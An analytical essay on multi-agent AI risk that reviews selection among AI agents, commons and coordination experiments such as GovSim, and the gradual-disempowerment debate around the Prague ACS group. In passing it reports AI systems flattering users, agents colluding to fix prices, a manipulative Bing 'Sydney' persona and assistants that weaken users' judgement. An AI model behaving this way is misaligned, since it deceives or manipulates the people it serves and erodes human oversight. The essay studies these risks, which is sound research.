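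They consider training the most important process for today's systems. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score on some objective. They also compare training to the development of a single organism, which seems more accurate. Gradient descent changes one model rather than choosing among a population, so by itself it does not meet the Lewontin conditions. Selection in Lewontin's sense begins when a developer trains several versions and builds the next one from the best.

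Replacement happens after training, when developers withdraw models that disappoint them, users switch to others, and regulators may ban some. Hendrycks's argument is about this process, but Hammond and colleagues say only that it could become more relevant in future.

Cultural transmission can happen without any change to the models. Agents may pick up prompts, strategies or habits from other agents, and the most effective of these may spread. This could be far faster than biological evolution because agents can pass on large amounts of information at once. It could also continue after release, when the developer no longer decides what an agent learns.

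Competition is different from all of these. The Uber crash involved competitive pressure without selection, and selection can also act on agents that never meet. For example, if people keep the assistants that flatter them and drop the rest, flattery will become more common among assistants.

Hammond and colleagues then distinguish dispositions from capabilities. A capability is something an agent can do, while a disposition is closer to a character trait, a tendency that affects how the agent pursues whatever goal it has. An agent may be able to deceive people without being inclined to, but it cannot deceive them habitually unless it has that ability.

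Hammond and colleagues suggest that competition could favour vengefulness, dishonesty and spite, especially if developers judge agents by how well they do compared with others. For example, an agent might be able to spend $1 to make a rival lose $3. It has no reason to do this if its owner rewards profit, but it gains if its owner rewards its lead over the rival, because that lead grows by $2. This suggestion is narrower and easier to test than Hendrycks's claim that selection tends to produce selfishness. They list it among the questions that researchers had largely left unanswered.

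Agents can also acquire bad dispositions from human writing and human feedback. In negotiations, people often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and they tend to think whatever suits them is fair. A model trained on human text may do the same. Hammond and colleagues include this under selection, but copying a fault from training data is mainly inheritance. In terms of the Price equation, it affects where the population starts and what its members pass on, rather than which members leave more copies.

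Agents can gain capabilities through an arms race, in which they repeatedly exploit one another's weaknesses and each has to learn something new to keep up. In one experiment, agents that played hide-and-seek against each other developed sophisticated tool use. Developers have used the same effect to train programs that play Go better than any human. The worry is that this effect might continue among agents in the outside world, where nobody has chosen which skills they should develop.

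### The driving test

CAIF's clearest demonstration of miscoordination is an experiment in which simulated cars on a two-lane road have to clear a path for an ambulance approaching from behind. The experimenters trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on what they described as the American rule, moving to the right, and another on what they described as the Indian rule, moving to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each scene to both models, and each then chose an action, such as changing lane or keeping its speed. A run counted as a failure if the cars blocked the ambulance.

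Two copies of GPT-3.5 without this training failed in 2 of 40 runs, while the American and Indian models together failed in 31 of 40. Each model was following the rules it had learned, so testing either one alone would have revealed no fault.

The high failure rate is not surprising, since the experimenters had trained the models to move in opposite directions. They also compared the mixed pair only with untrained models. Two American models on the same road would have made a better comparison, because the specialised training might have damaged the models' driving in some other way. Hammond and colleagues say the test is simple and may not reflect real vehicles, which have complex sensors and continuous control. The test shows that sensible rules can clash, which was already clear, but not how often independently built agents will end up with clashing rules.

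*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to answering that. "Zero-shot" coordination means working with a partner without having practised together. The study has language models write programs to play cooperative games, without teaching the agents opposing rules, and compares how well each program does with a copy of itself and with a program written separately. In the game Cat & Dog, a light can signal which animal is present. "On" can mean cat or dog, and either convention earns the maximum score of 10 as long as both players use it. The programs did worse with separately written ones than with their own copies because they had settled on incompatible conventions. The same kind of failure appeared in the card game Hanabi, which is more complex.

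*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested models considerably newer than GPT-3.5, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. One of its tasks involves a narrow tunnel where one agent has to give way. Waymo's self-driving cars have already had this problem.

Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to decline as models became better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. The 2026 results suggest that models still invent arbitrary conventions when they can't talk. They don't refute the prediction, since agents that can talk before they act could agree on what the light means. Hammond and colleagues had already named split-second decisions as a case where the problem might persist.

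### Sharing a lake

CAIF's discussion of conflict draws on a simulation called GovSim. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave groups of five AI agents a resource to share for up to twelve simulated months. In one version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what the others took, and then discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and the fishing ends. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

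The group can catch up to half the fish each month without shrinking the stock. If there are *h* tons of fish and the group catches *x*, next month's stock is 2(*h* − *x*), which is at least *h* as long as *x* is no more than *h*/2. From a full lake of 100 tons, the five agents can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, so each would catch 120 tons over a year. If they empty the lake in the first month and share the catch equally, each gets only 20 tons.

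Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, using the same model for every agent in a group. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in eight of its fifteen runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% of runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never sustained the resource for the full year, and several used it up in the first month.

Hammond and colleagues connect these results with earlier research in which one agent takes too much, others retaliate by taking more, and the resource collapses. Retaliation can't explain why the weakest models failed, because their groups emptied the lake in the first month, before anyone could retaliate. Piatti and colleagues instead blame poor foresight, and much of their evidence supports this. Models that chose a sustainable catch when tested alone also survived longer in the simulation, and the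 relationship accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. The researchers also tried adding a sentence stating how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. This didn't change anyone's incentives, but groups lasted four months longer on average.

One further test did involve a real difference of interests. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, though in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

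Other researchers have since adapted GovSim in many ways. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussions and the hint about consequences, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links the agents in chains, stars and trees. The 54% that CAIF quotes describes models available in 2024, not current ones.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models, including the newer GPT-5 and Grok 4.1, in groups that shared a resource and gave some members power over others, such as a boss over workers. GPT-4o and o3 reasoned accurately about the resource and made it last. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini scored almost perfectly on several of the same reasoning tasks but used up the resource sooner. This weakens the close link between reasoning and survival that Piatti and colleagues found. Foresight may be enough to preserve a resource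 when members are equals, but less useful when one member can take more than its share.

### Passing strategies from one generation to the next

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports the experiment that bears most directly on the selection argument. Twelve agents start with 10 units of a resource each and play twelve rounds of a giving game. In each round the agents form random pairs, and one member of each pair, the donor, may give up some of its units. The recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet more than once, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour. But the donor sees how generous the recipient was last time, along with some information about the recipient's earlier partner, so an agent may benefit from a reputation for giving.

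After each game, for ten generations, the six richest agents survive and six new ones replace the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own versions. Vallinder and Hughes designed the procedure to meet the Lewontin conditions. Strategies vary because of chance differences in the models' output, new agents inherit them by reading what the survivors wrote, and some strategies are more successful than others because only the richest agents survive.

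Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents finished with the most resources on average, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. On average across runs, only the Claude groups reliably improved over the generations, but cooperation built up in only three of their five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. A small difference at the start may have decided the outcome, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

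CAIF's account of this experiment is unreliable. Hammond and colleagues report cooperation rates of about 80–90% for Claude, about 70% and falling for GPT-4, and often below 60% for Gemini. The main text of the original paper contains no such rates. It measures final resources and the size of donations, and it ranks Gemini above GPT-4o on resources. The 80–90% figure also can't be the share that Claude agents gave away throughout, since they began by giving away around half. The graph in CAIF's report shows resources, so it doesn't support the percentages printed beside it.

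A graph of final resources makes a moderate difference in generosity look enormous, because gifts multiply from round to round. Under the game's rules, the average agent ends with 10 units if nobody gives anything, about 390 if every donor gives half, about 13,000 if every donor gives nine-tenths, and 30,720 if every donor gives everything.

Hammond and colleagues also say that the models had similar capabilities, and infer that dispositions matter. The claim of similar capabilities is doubtful for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which cost $0.09 a run, compared with $6.90 for GPT-4o and $10.21 for Claude. But Gemini did better than GPT-4o, so capability alone can't explain the results.

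The result is some evidence against the claim that selection tends to produce selfishness. Only the richer half survived, so every gift helped a rival overtake the giver, yet in three Claude runs the agents became more generous. Hendrycks could reply that he expected AI systems to cooperate with one another and doubted only that they would also cooperate with people, who were absent from the game.

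It is also unclear how much of the change was due to selection. Vallinder and Hughes looked closely at the most successful Claude run, where donations rose by an average of 4.35% a generation. In six generations, more generous agents were more likely to survive, but the effect appeared weak. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, this difference between new agents and survivors belongs to the transmission term. Because Claude tended to revise advice to be more generous, donations might have risen even if survival had been random. Vallinder and Hughes say that a proper test, which they did not run, would compare the new agents against a fixed background population.

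In a second version of the experiment, agents could punish others by giving up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents hardly ever did this, and their groups tended to become richer. Gemini groups became much poorer because their agents punished in about 14% of encounters.

Every agent in a run used the same model, so the experiment selected among strategies, not models. It can't show whether a generous Claude agent would survive among GPT-4o agents, or which of the two a paying customer would keep. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that mixed populations are far more likely in practice. They also suggest letting agents gossip about one another. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) takes up that idea and analyses when public gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents that never meet twice.

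### Whether aligning each agent is enough

Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its owner is not enough to make a group of agents safe. This is hard to dispute in the narrow sense of alignment they use, because making agents obedient does not resolve conflicts between their owners. They give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The assistant serves its user perfectly, but if every diner had one, restaurants could not tell which bookings were real.

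The report adds that the outcome can be disastrous even when the agents' objectives are almost identical and their interests don't clash. For example, two cars may both try to let an ambulance through and still block it.

Better single-system alignment would remove some of the listed risks. It would deal with agents that are vengeful or dishonest against their owners' wishes, and with agents that work together against an owner they all serve. It would also help with faults that many agents share, because much of the world's AI runs on a few underlying models. A flaw in one model can appear in thousands of agents at once, but correcting the model would correct them all. Better alignment would not stop price-fixing that profits every owner involved, and a more obedient agent might keep to such an arrangement more dependably. Nor would it prevent runaway reactions between agents that are each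 doing what they should.

A broader kind of alignment, in which agents also cared about everyone they affected, would prevent more of these problems. The assistant would book only one table, and the vending machines would not fix prices. Problems of information and coordination would remain, because a well-meaning driver may still not know which way to move, and an honest seller may still be unable to prove their honesty to a buyer. It would also be commercially difficult, since companies would have to sell agents that sometimes put strangers ahead of the customer.

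Greater capability is another possible remedy. Hammond and colleagues expect it to reduce miscoordination, but warn that it may make conflict and collusion worse. The experimental results don't fully fit that division. Newer models still miscoordinate when they can't communicate, while in GovSim, which CAIF classes as conflict, the models that reasoned better generally made the resource last longer, at least when no member had power over the rest. It probably matters more whether the agents are failing by their own standards. A group that empties the lake in the first month gets a sixth of what it could have had, so its members have a strong reason to learn restraint. Sellers who fix prices already get what they want, and better planning would only help them keep prices high.

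## The Prague group's argument about gradual disempowerment

Two vending-machine agents that fix prices harm their customers even though each does what its owner asks. ACS, a research group at Charles University in Prague, extends this kind of argument to whole societies. It argues that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if every AI system follows its instructions.

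### The research programme

Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak formed the core of the group at its launch, according to *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022). They based it at Charles University's Centre for Theoretical Study, a small institute that also houses statistical physicists, evolutionary biologists and cultural anthropologists. Kulveit has a doctorate in physics and a background in complex networks, and was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Jan Kulveit*, his profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The group studies systems made up of both people and AIs. Its aim, according to the university's *Natural and artificial intelligence*, is to keep such systems safe and in line with values such as freedom, kindness and justice.

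The founders began from what they called alignment interfaces, the boundaries between systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI system, a company and a government, or two governments. Most safety research picked one boundary and assumed somebody else would deal with the rest separately. The founders thought the problems at these boundaries would strongly affect one another. For example, an AI system that was good at persuading people might suit its developer but disrupt politics. A commenter on the announcement replied with what they called "the reigning orthodoxy", that the problem at the boundary between developers and a single AI is far harder and more lethal than the problem at any other.

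The announcement listed three research problems, and all of them reappear in the later argument:

- Hierarchical agency: companies, states and social movements can behave like agents with goals of their own, although they consist of people with different goals. Game theory describes dealings between equals, but nothing comparable describes how such a body and its members use or change one another.
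- Inconsistent principals: people want incompatible things, so "aligned with this person" can mean several different things.
- AI ecosystems: where many AI systems coexist and none can take over, selection may push them towards particular forms, and patterns may emerge that act as if they had goals.

In February 2023 the group followed this with *Cyborg Periods*, a post arguing that there will be several AI transitions rather than one. In May 2024 Kulveit discussed hierarchical agency with podcast host Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, and that November he published an essay on the subject.

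### Why societies serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025. Kulveit wrote it with Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. Only Kulveit and Ammann listed ACS as an affiliation. Krueger had co-written *ARCHES* with Andrew Critch five years earlier.

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think modern economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned, through what they call explicit and implicit alignment. Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the systems' need for human labour and thought, which means they cannot neglect people too badly without damaging themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment contributes more,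 and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Cheap and capable AI would directly remove the need for people. It would also weaken deliberate controls such as strikes and boycotts, since employers could buy the same work elsewhere and boycotters might have hardly any money.

Companies want lower costs, governments want efficient offices, and lonely people want patient company. Each has a good reason to use AI a little more, and humans lose influence as a side effect of all these choices together. This can happen even if no AI system schemes or seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

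Parts of the argument are older. Kulveit and colleagues credit Hendrycks's work on selection and Paul Christiano's 2019 description of a slow catastrophe in which machine learning pursues whatever people can measure. The closest precedent is a 2023 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell, which describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another until they have no commercial reason to protect human beings. The 2025 paper adds culture and the state, and explains how losses of human influence would reinforce one another.

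### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If American businesses neglected people, they would therefore lose most of their customers and workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may leave people no other work to move to, because it could do the new tasks too. In a simplified model they include, wages rise while automation is partial, then collapse before it is complete, so rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

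Expectations could speed up the change. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, and the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to automate.

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

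"Gradual Disempowerment" describes culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas, customs and stories spread from person to person, some because they are useful and others because they exploit human weaknesses. A custom that ruined the people who practised it would tend to disappear with them, which has loosely limited how destructive a culture could become. If AI systems also write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting any human community, or even while harming all of them.

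An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The harm was slight, and nobody has measured how far the pattern spread, but the case shows how a cultural pattern could persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

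States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. Even a dictator needs guards, who sometimes refuse to obey. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check and might let a government stop protests before they grow. Laws drafted and interpreted by AI systems could also become too complex for citizens to challenge.

The main historical evidence for this argument comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income rather than by their citizens' taxes. Their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and they have less reason to give anyone else a say. The comparison is suggestive, but it is better evidence about countries that never became democratic than about democracies that acquire a new source of income. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, but it also taxes wages heavily,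 so it isn't a clean test.

### How one loss leads to another

A hypothetical country shows how the three losses could combine. Its yearly income is 100 units, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. A flat tax of 30% raises 18 units from wages and 12 from profits, leaving workers with 42 to spend and owners with 28.

AI then raises national income to 250, but wages fall to 10 and profits rise to 240. The same tax now raises 75, of which only 3 comes from wages. The government pays workers 35 in benefits. This brings their spending money back to 42 and leaves 40 for everything else, up from 30.

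| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' spending money | 42 | 42 |
| Workers' share of all private spending money | 60% | 20% |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 4% |
| Share of workers' spending money that comes from benefits | 0% | 83% |

Nobody is poorer, and the owners have six times as much as before. But the economy now mainly produces what the owners want, a general strike would stop little production, and the workers live mostly on payments that the government could cut. Redistribution solves the economic problem by making people dependent on a state that no longer needs them, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden.

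Culture matters when somebody proposes cutting benefits. Companies that want lower taxes can pay for AI-written campaigns against the benefits, and many workers get their news and advice from assistants run by the same companies. If the campaign succeeds and benefits fall by half, the workers lose 42% of their spending money. They then have less to spend on their own politics and media, which makes the next cut easier. The tobacco industry similarly used its profits for decades to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

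*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the loss "effectively irreversible" because people would need the powers they had lost to undo it. The workers in the example can't earn wages that nobody wants to pay, and they can't threaten to strike. They can still vote, and if they are a majority they can elect a government that protects the benefits. The argument therefore depends heavily on votes losing their influence, either through persuasion or because elected politicians come to rely on AI systems for advice, drafting and administration. This is its least certain step, because it requires established democracies to fail, while the economic step requires only cheaper labour.

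Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of important decisions, faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more they cost, the more companies and countries gain by evading them. They say nobody has a plausible plan to stop the process, and they call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole civilisation of people and machines serving human values.

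### Where selection enters

Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist replacing people will "eventually be displaced by those who do not". The argument is about selection among companies and states rather than AI systems. Companies differ in how much they delegate to AI, and they tend to keep their ways of working. If those that delegate more also grow faster, human oversight becomes rarer even if no company changes its policy.

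Oversight could also decline without selection, if managers anticipated the competition and cut their staff to keep up. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a formal economic model, distinguishes two ways AI could displace workers. If mixed teams of people and machines are workable, each firm may reduce its human share bit by bit as AI improves, and output and employment change smoothly. This is adaptation under competitive pressure. If firms are either all human or all machine, a small improvement in AI can eliminate every human firm at once, which is selection. Unemployment might rise slowly and then jump, so steady progress in AI need not bring the steady loss of jobs that the word "gradual" suggests.

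Selection is weaker among states because there are few of them, they seldom disappear, and they can copy a rival's methods long before the rival conquers them. They still respond to competitive pressure, as when a government automates its army because a neighbour has done so. Selection matters more in culture, where huge numbers of variants compete and most die out. The danger there is that AI changes which variants survive.

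Other parts of the argument don't depend on competition. If a single company ran the invented country's whole economy and had no rivals, it would still save money by replacing workers, the government would still get 96% of its revenue from profits, and a strike would still be useless. The argument also doesn't depend on AI systems being selfish, because an obedient system can take over a job as easily as a selfish one. Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks, that people breed AI systems for obedience, therefore doesn't apply here.

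### Would owners keep control?

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asked when humans had ever been in control. Kulveit and colleagues can largely accept that humans never had firm control, since they claim only that social systems have depended on people, and they point out that such systems have done terrible things even so. Those systems can still become less responsive to people than they have been.

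Tom Davidson's objections, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, are more detailed and weaken the argument more. Davidson accepts that human wages may vanish but points out that people own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied systems will push those wages down towards the cost of running them, so they will save little, and governments can tax the rest. The likely result is extreme inequality among people, as in the invented country, where influence passes from workers to owners.

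Davidson then asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could all lose power as well. If AI is aligned, they can ask truthful advisers what is about to happen, and there are few enough of them to reach a deal. Davidson guesses that if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

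Kulveit replied in the comments that formal ownership doesn't necessarily bring real power. Britain collects its taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say over them. Property rights depend on the state to enforce them, so wealthy owners would need the state to stay on their side. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, added that theft does limited damage to someone who can still earn a wage but could ruin someone who lives on savings alone.

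The example of the English kings has two weaknesses. Another commenter pointed out that the kings lost power through rebellion, one execution and the overthrow of James II, rather than drifting out of it. Their power also passed to other people, in parliament and elsewhere, which fits Davidson's prediction better than Kulveit's.

Kulveit has a better reply, based on hierarchical agency. Companies and governments will probably align their AI systems to the institution rather than to whoever currently heads it. A government's AI might then serve the state so faithfully that ministers only approved its decisions. If it obeyed the president personally instead, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and many people would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the change coming and alter the AI's goals. Kulveit had already argued that the people nominally in charge of large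 institutions often serve them more than they direct them. That describes many ministers and chief executives, but it doesn't settle Davidson's question, because it doesn't show that they would keep serving an institution that was about to make them powerless.

One of the paper's authors suggested in the same discussion that leaders might give up control knowingly. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI inherit everything afterwards, and rivals would have to make similar bargains to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to share the benefits, and no division is obviously right.

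Much of the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for a system that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well, but concedes that if the word meant carrying out what humanity would want after full reflection, the convincing versions of the argument would depend on misalignment. Even under Kulveit's weaker definition, Davidson is much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. The case Davidson takes most seriously is an intermediate one, in which AI systems don't seek power but flatter their users, play down distant dangers and serve human interests imperfectly. People might prefer such systems to honest ones and adopt beliefs that excuse the choice. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected, though still unlikely.

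It is plausible that most people would lose influence if their labour lost its value, and Davidson agrees that this is a risk. The stronger claim, that even the owners of the AI systems would lose influence, depends on a further mechanism that nobody has described in convincing detail. The difference may matter little to someone without capital, but it affects the remedy, because if a few people hold the power, others can identify and oppose them.

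### Acting early or waiting

Davidson also argues for postponing most work on the problem, because a slow process gives people time to study it and they will have better AI to help them by the time the problem arrives. Kulveit and colleagues reply in the paper that the process may disable the usual means of correction. In the invented country, workers have the most leverage at the start, when there is least evidence that they will need it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

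Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the Prague group's paper includes feedback that would worsen disempowerment but leaves out feedback that would slow it. Workers who lose their jobs may organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811–1812. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than textile workers were, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike over the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's companies.

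Kulveit and colleagues discuss unrest mainly to say that AI-equipped security forces could suppress it. That answer applies only after the police and army have automated, and Jedlička's point is about what happens before then. The paper's reply on differences between countries is stronger. If countries that protect human jobs grow more slowly, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. How much this matters depends on how much growth those countries lose, which the paper doesn't estimate.

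### Models and measurements

The paper contains no formal model of the whole process. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) said that gradual disempowerment still needed a framework that clearly defined it, even for military AI alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has since defined surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Depending on AI is not enough to meet this definition. The workers in the invented country depend on benefits but can still vote, so they would not meet it.

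Most of the models cover only one part of the argument. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) measures human economic power as people's share of all labour income, and assumes that human wages fall exponentially as machines do more of the work. The decline in human power is therefore largely an assumption of the model. The paper also leaves out income from capital, the basis of Davidson's objection, and concludes that power passes to whoever controls the machines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the economic part into a flowchart that runs from widespread use of AI to people who can't afford to survive. It recommends ensuring that people's needs are met, a remedy that Kulveit and colleagues say would shift the burden to the state.

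The hope that AI advisers would protect people now has a model of its own. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a person's disempowerment at time *t* as

Dis*ₜ* = V(alone) − E[V*ₜ*(with adviser)]

V(alone) is the value the person could have secured at the outset with no adviser. The other term is the value they can expect given how they actually respond to the advice, judged by their original goals. If someone could have reached 10 alone and can now expect 7, the index is 3. It would be negative if the adviser left them better off. Under one further assumption, the person's ability to fall back on their own judgement shrinks as the adviser's influence grows, even if the person's goals never change. The model leaves out advisers that change what people want, the possibility that matters most in Kulveit's account of culture. It shows that advice can weaken the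 person who takes it, but not that aligned advisers would do this.

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) examined whether the danger of disempowerment would remain if people could always switch AI systems off. Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and Duvenaud mentored the project. An off switch protects people only if they are willing to use it, and they might not be if their country's hospitals and power stations ran on AI.

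The largest body of data so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, including Duvenaud and Douglas, who was by then at ACS, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, users asked for word-for-word romantic messages and instructions on when to send them, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Some users who had sent messages Claude drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

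Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not explain the increase, which may reflect a change in who submits ratings.

Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average. This finding is the most relevant to the selection argument because developers use human approval in training. If developers reward what users like at the time, they may unintentionally favour assistants that weaken users' judgement. The ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

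Sharma and colleagues connect their results to gradual disempowerment. If teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone, but produce work that reflects human values less well, more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people want. The study didn't test whether this is happening. That would require measures like those Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make.

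## Evolutionary biologists and complexity researchers join the argument

Kulveit and colleagues predicted that organisations that keep people in charge would lose ground to those that don't, but offered no mathematical model of how. Academics outside the safety organisations had been building models of this kind for years. Their main tool was evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads when its users do better than others, either because its users multiply or because others copy them.

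### A model of the AI race

The Anh Han of Teesside University published *To Regulate or Not* with Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts in 2020. In their model, teams race through a fixed number of development rounds towards a prize, such as dominance of a market. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. Teams also earn a small income in each round, which a team loses if it is caught skipping precautions. The first team to finish takes the prize, and two that finish together split it. But a team that skips precautions runs a risk *p* of a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. Teams sometimes copy others that earned more.

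In a short race the prize outweighs everything else, so the result depends on *s* and *p*. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast and brings a 50% risk of disaster. If winning the whole prize at the careful pace is worth 1 per round of work, the average payoffs are:

| | Against a careful team | Against a careless team |
|---|---|---|
| A careful team earns | 0.5 | 0 |
| A careless team earns | 0.75 | 0.375 |

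A careless team earns more than a careful one against either kind of rival. Carelessness therefore spreads until every team earns 0.375, although each would have earned 0.5 if all had stayed careful. In general, the teams are better off if all are careful when the risk *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, careless teams still earn more when *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). The dilemma exists when both conditions hold, which for an *s* of 1.5 means risks from 33% to 78%.

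Regulation corrects a conflict between what each team prefers and what is best for all of them only inside that band. Above it, disasters are so common that careful teams win without help. Below it, a rule that made everyone careful would lower the teams' average earnings. In long races the daily cost of precautions matters more than the distant prize, and Han and colleagues found conditions in which encouraging risk-taking would even be beneficial. A regulator would therefore need to know both how dangerous the race is and how soon it could end.

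The lower limit is a doubtful guide to policy. Under it, a 30% risk of disaster is acceptable in exchange for speed because the model includes only the racers' earnings. If a disaster also hurt people with no stake in the race, precautions would be worthwhile at much lower risks.

The race meets the Lewontin conditions because teams differ, tend to keep their strategies, and copy successful rivals. But as in the Prague group's argument about companies, the conduct of developers evolves, not the AI systems they build.

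Han's teams consider only the current race. Wolfram Barfuss and four colleagues studied longer horizons in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy for long-term collective action under risk of collapse* (2020). Their actors share an environment that may collapse, and each chooses whether to give something up to help protect it. Short-sighted actors face a tragedy of the commons, in which each does best by not helping. If the collapse is severe and distant enough, helping is the best choice for actors who give enough weight to the future, whatever the others do.

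Barfuss and colleagues, who were writing with climate change in mind, found that as the number of actors grows, the loss needed to change their incentives approaches a fixed amount *per actor*. A collapse that is terrible in total may therefore change nobody's behaviour if each actor expects to bear only a small part of it. An AI company in that position might still cut corners even if it cared a great deal about the next fifty years.

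### Could people and AI become one individual?

These models take the players as given, but evolution sometimes produces new kinds of player. A major evolutionary transition in individuality happens when things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. The parts lose much of their independence because they leave descendants mainly through the whole.

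Biologists distinguish two kinds of transition. In a fraternal transition, the parts are relatives, like the cells of one body. In an egalitarian transition, they are unrelated, as when two free-living microbes merged to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. One of those microbes became the mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and still contain some bacterial DNA.

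Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing dependence could make people and AI function as one integrated individual, with selection acting on the pair. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's statement on their article, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), describes a possible division of labour in which people supply energy and reproduction while AI handles information. The early signs it lists include AI's influence on whom people meet and marry, and people's reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

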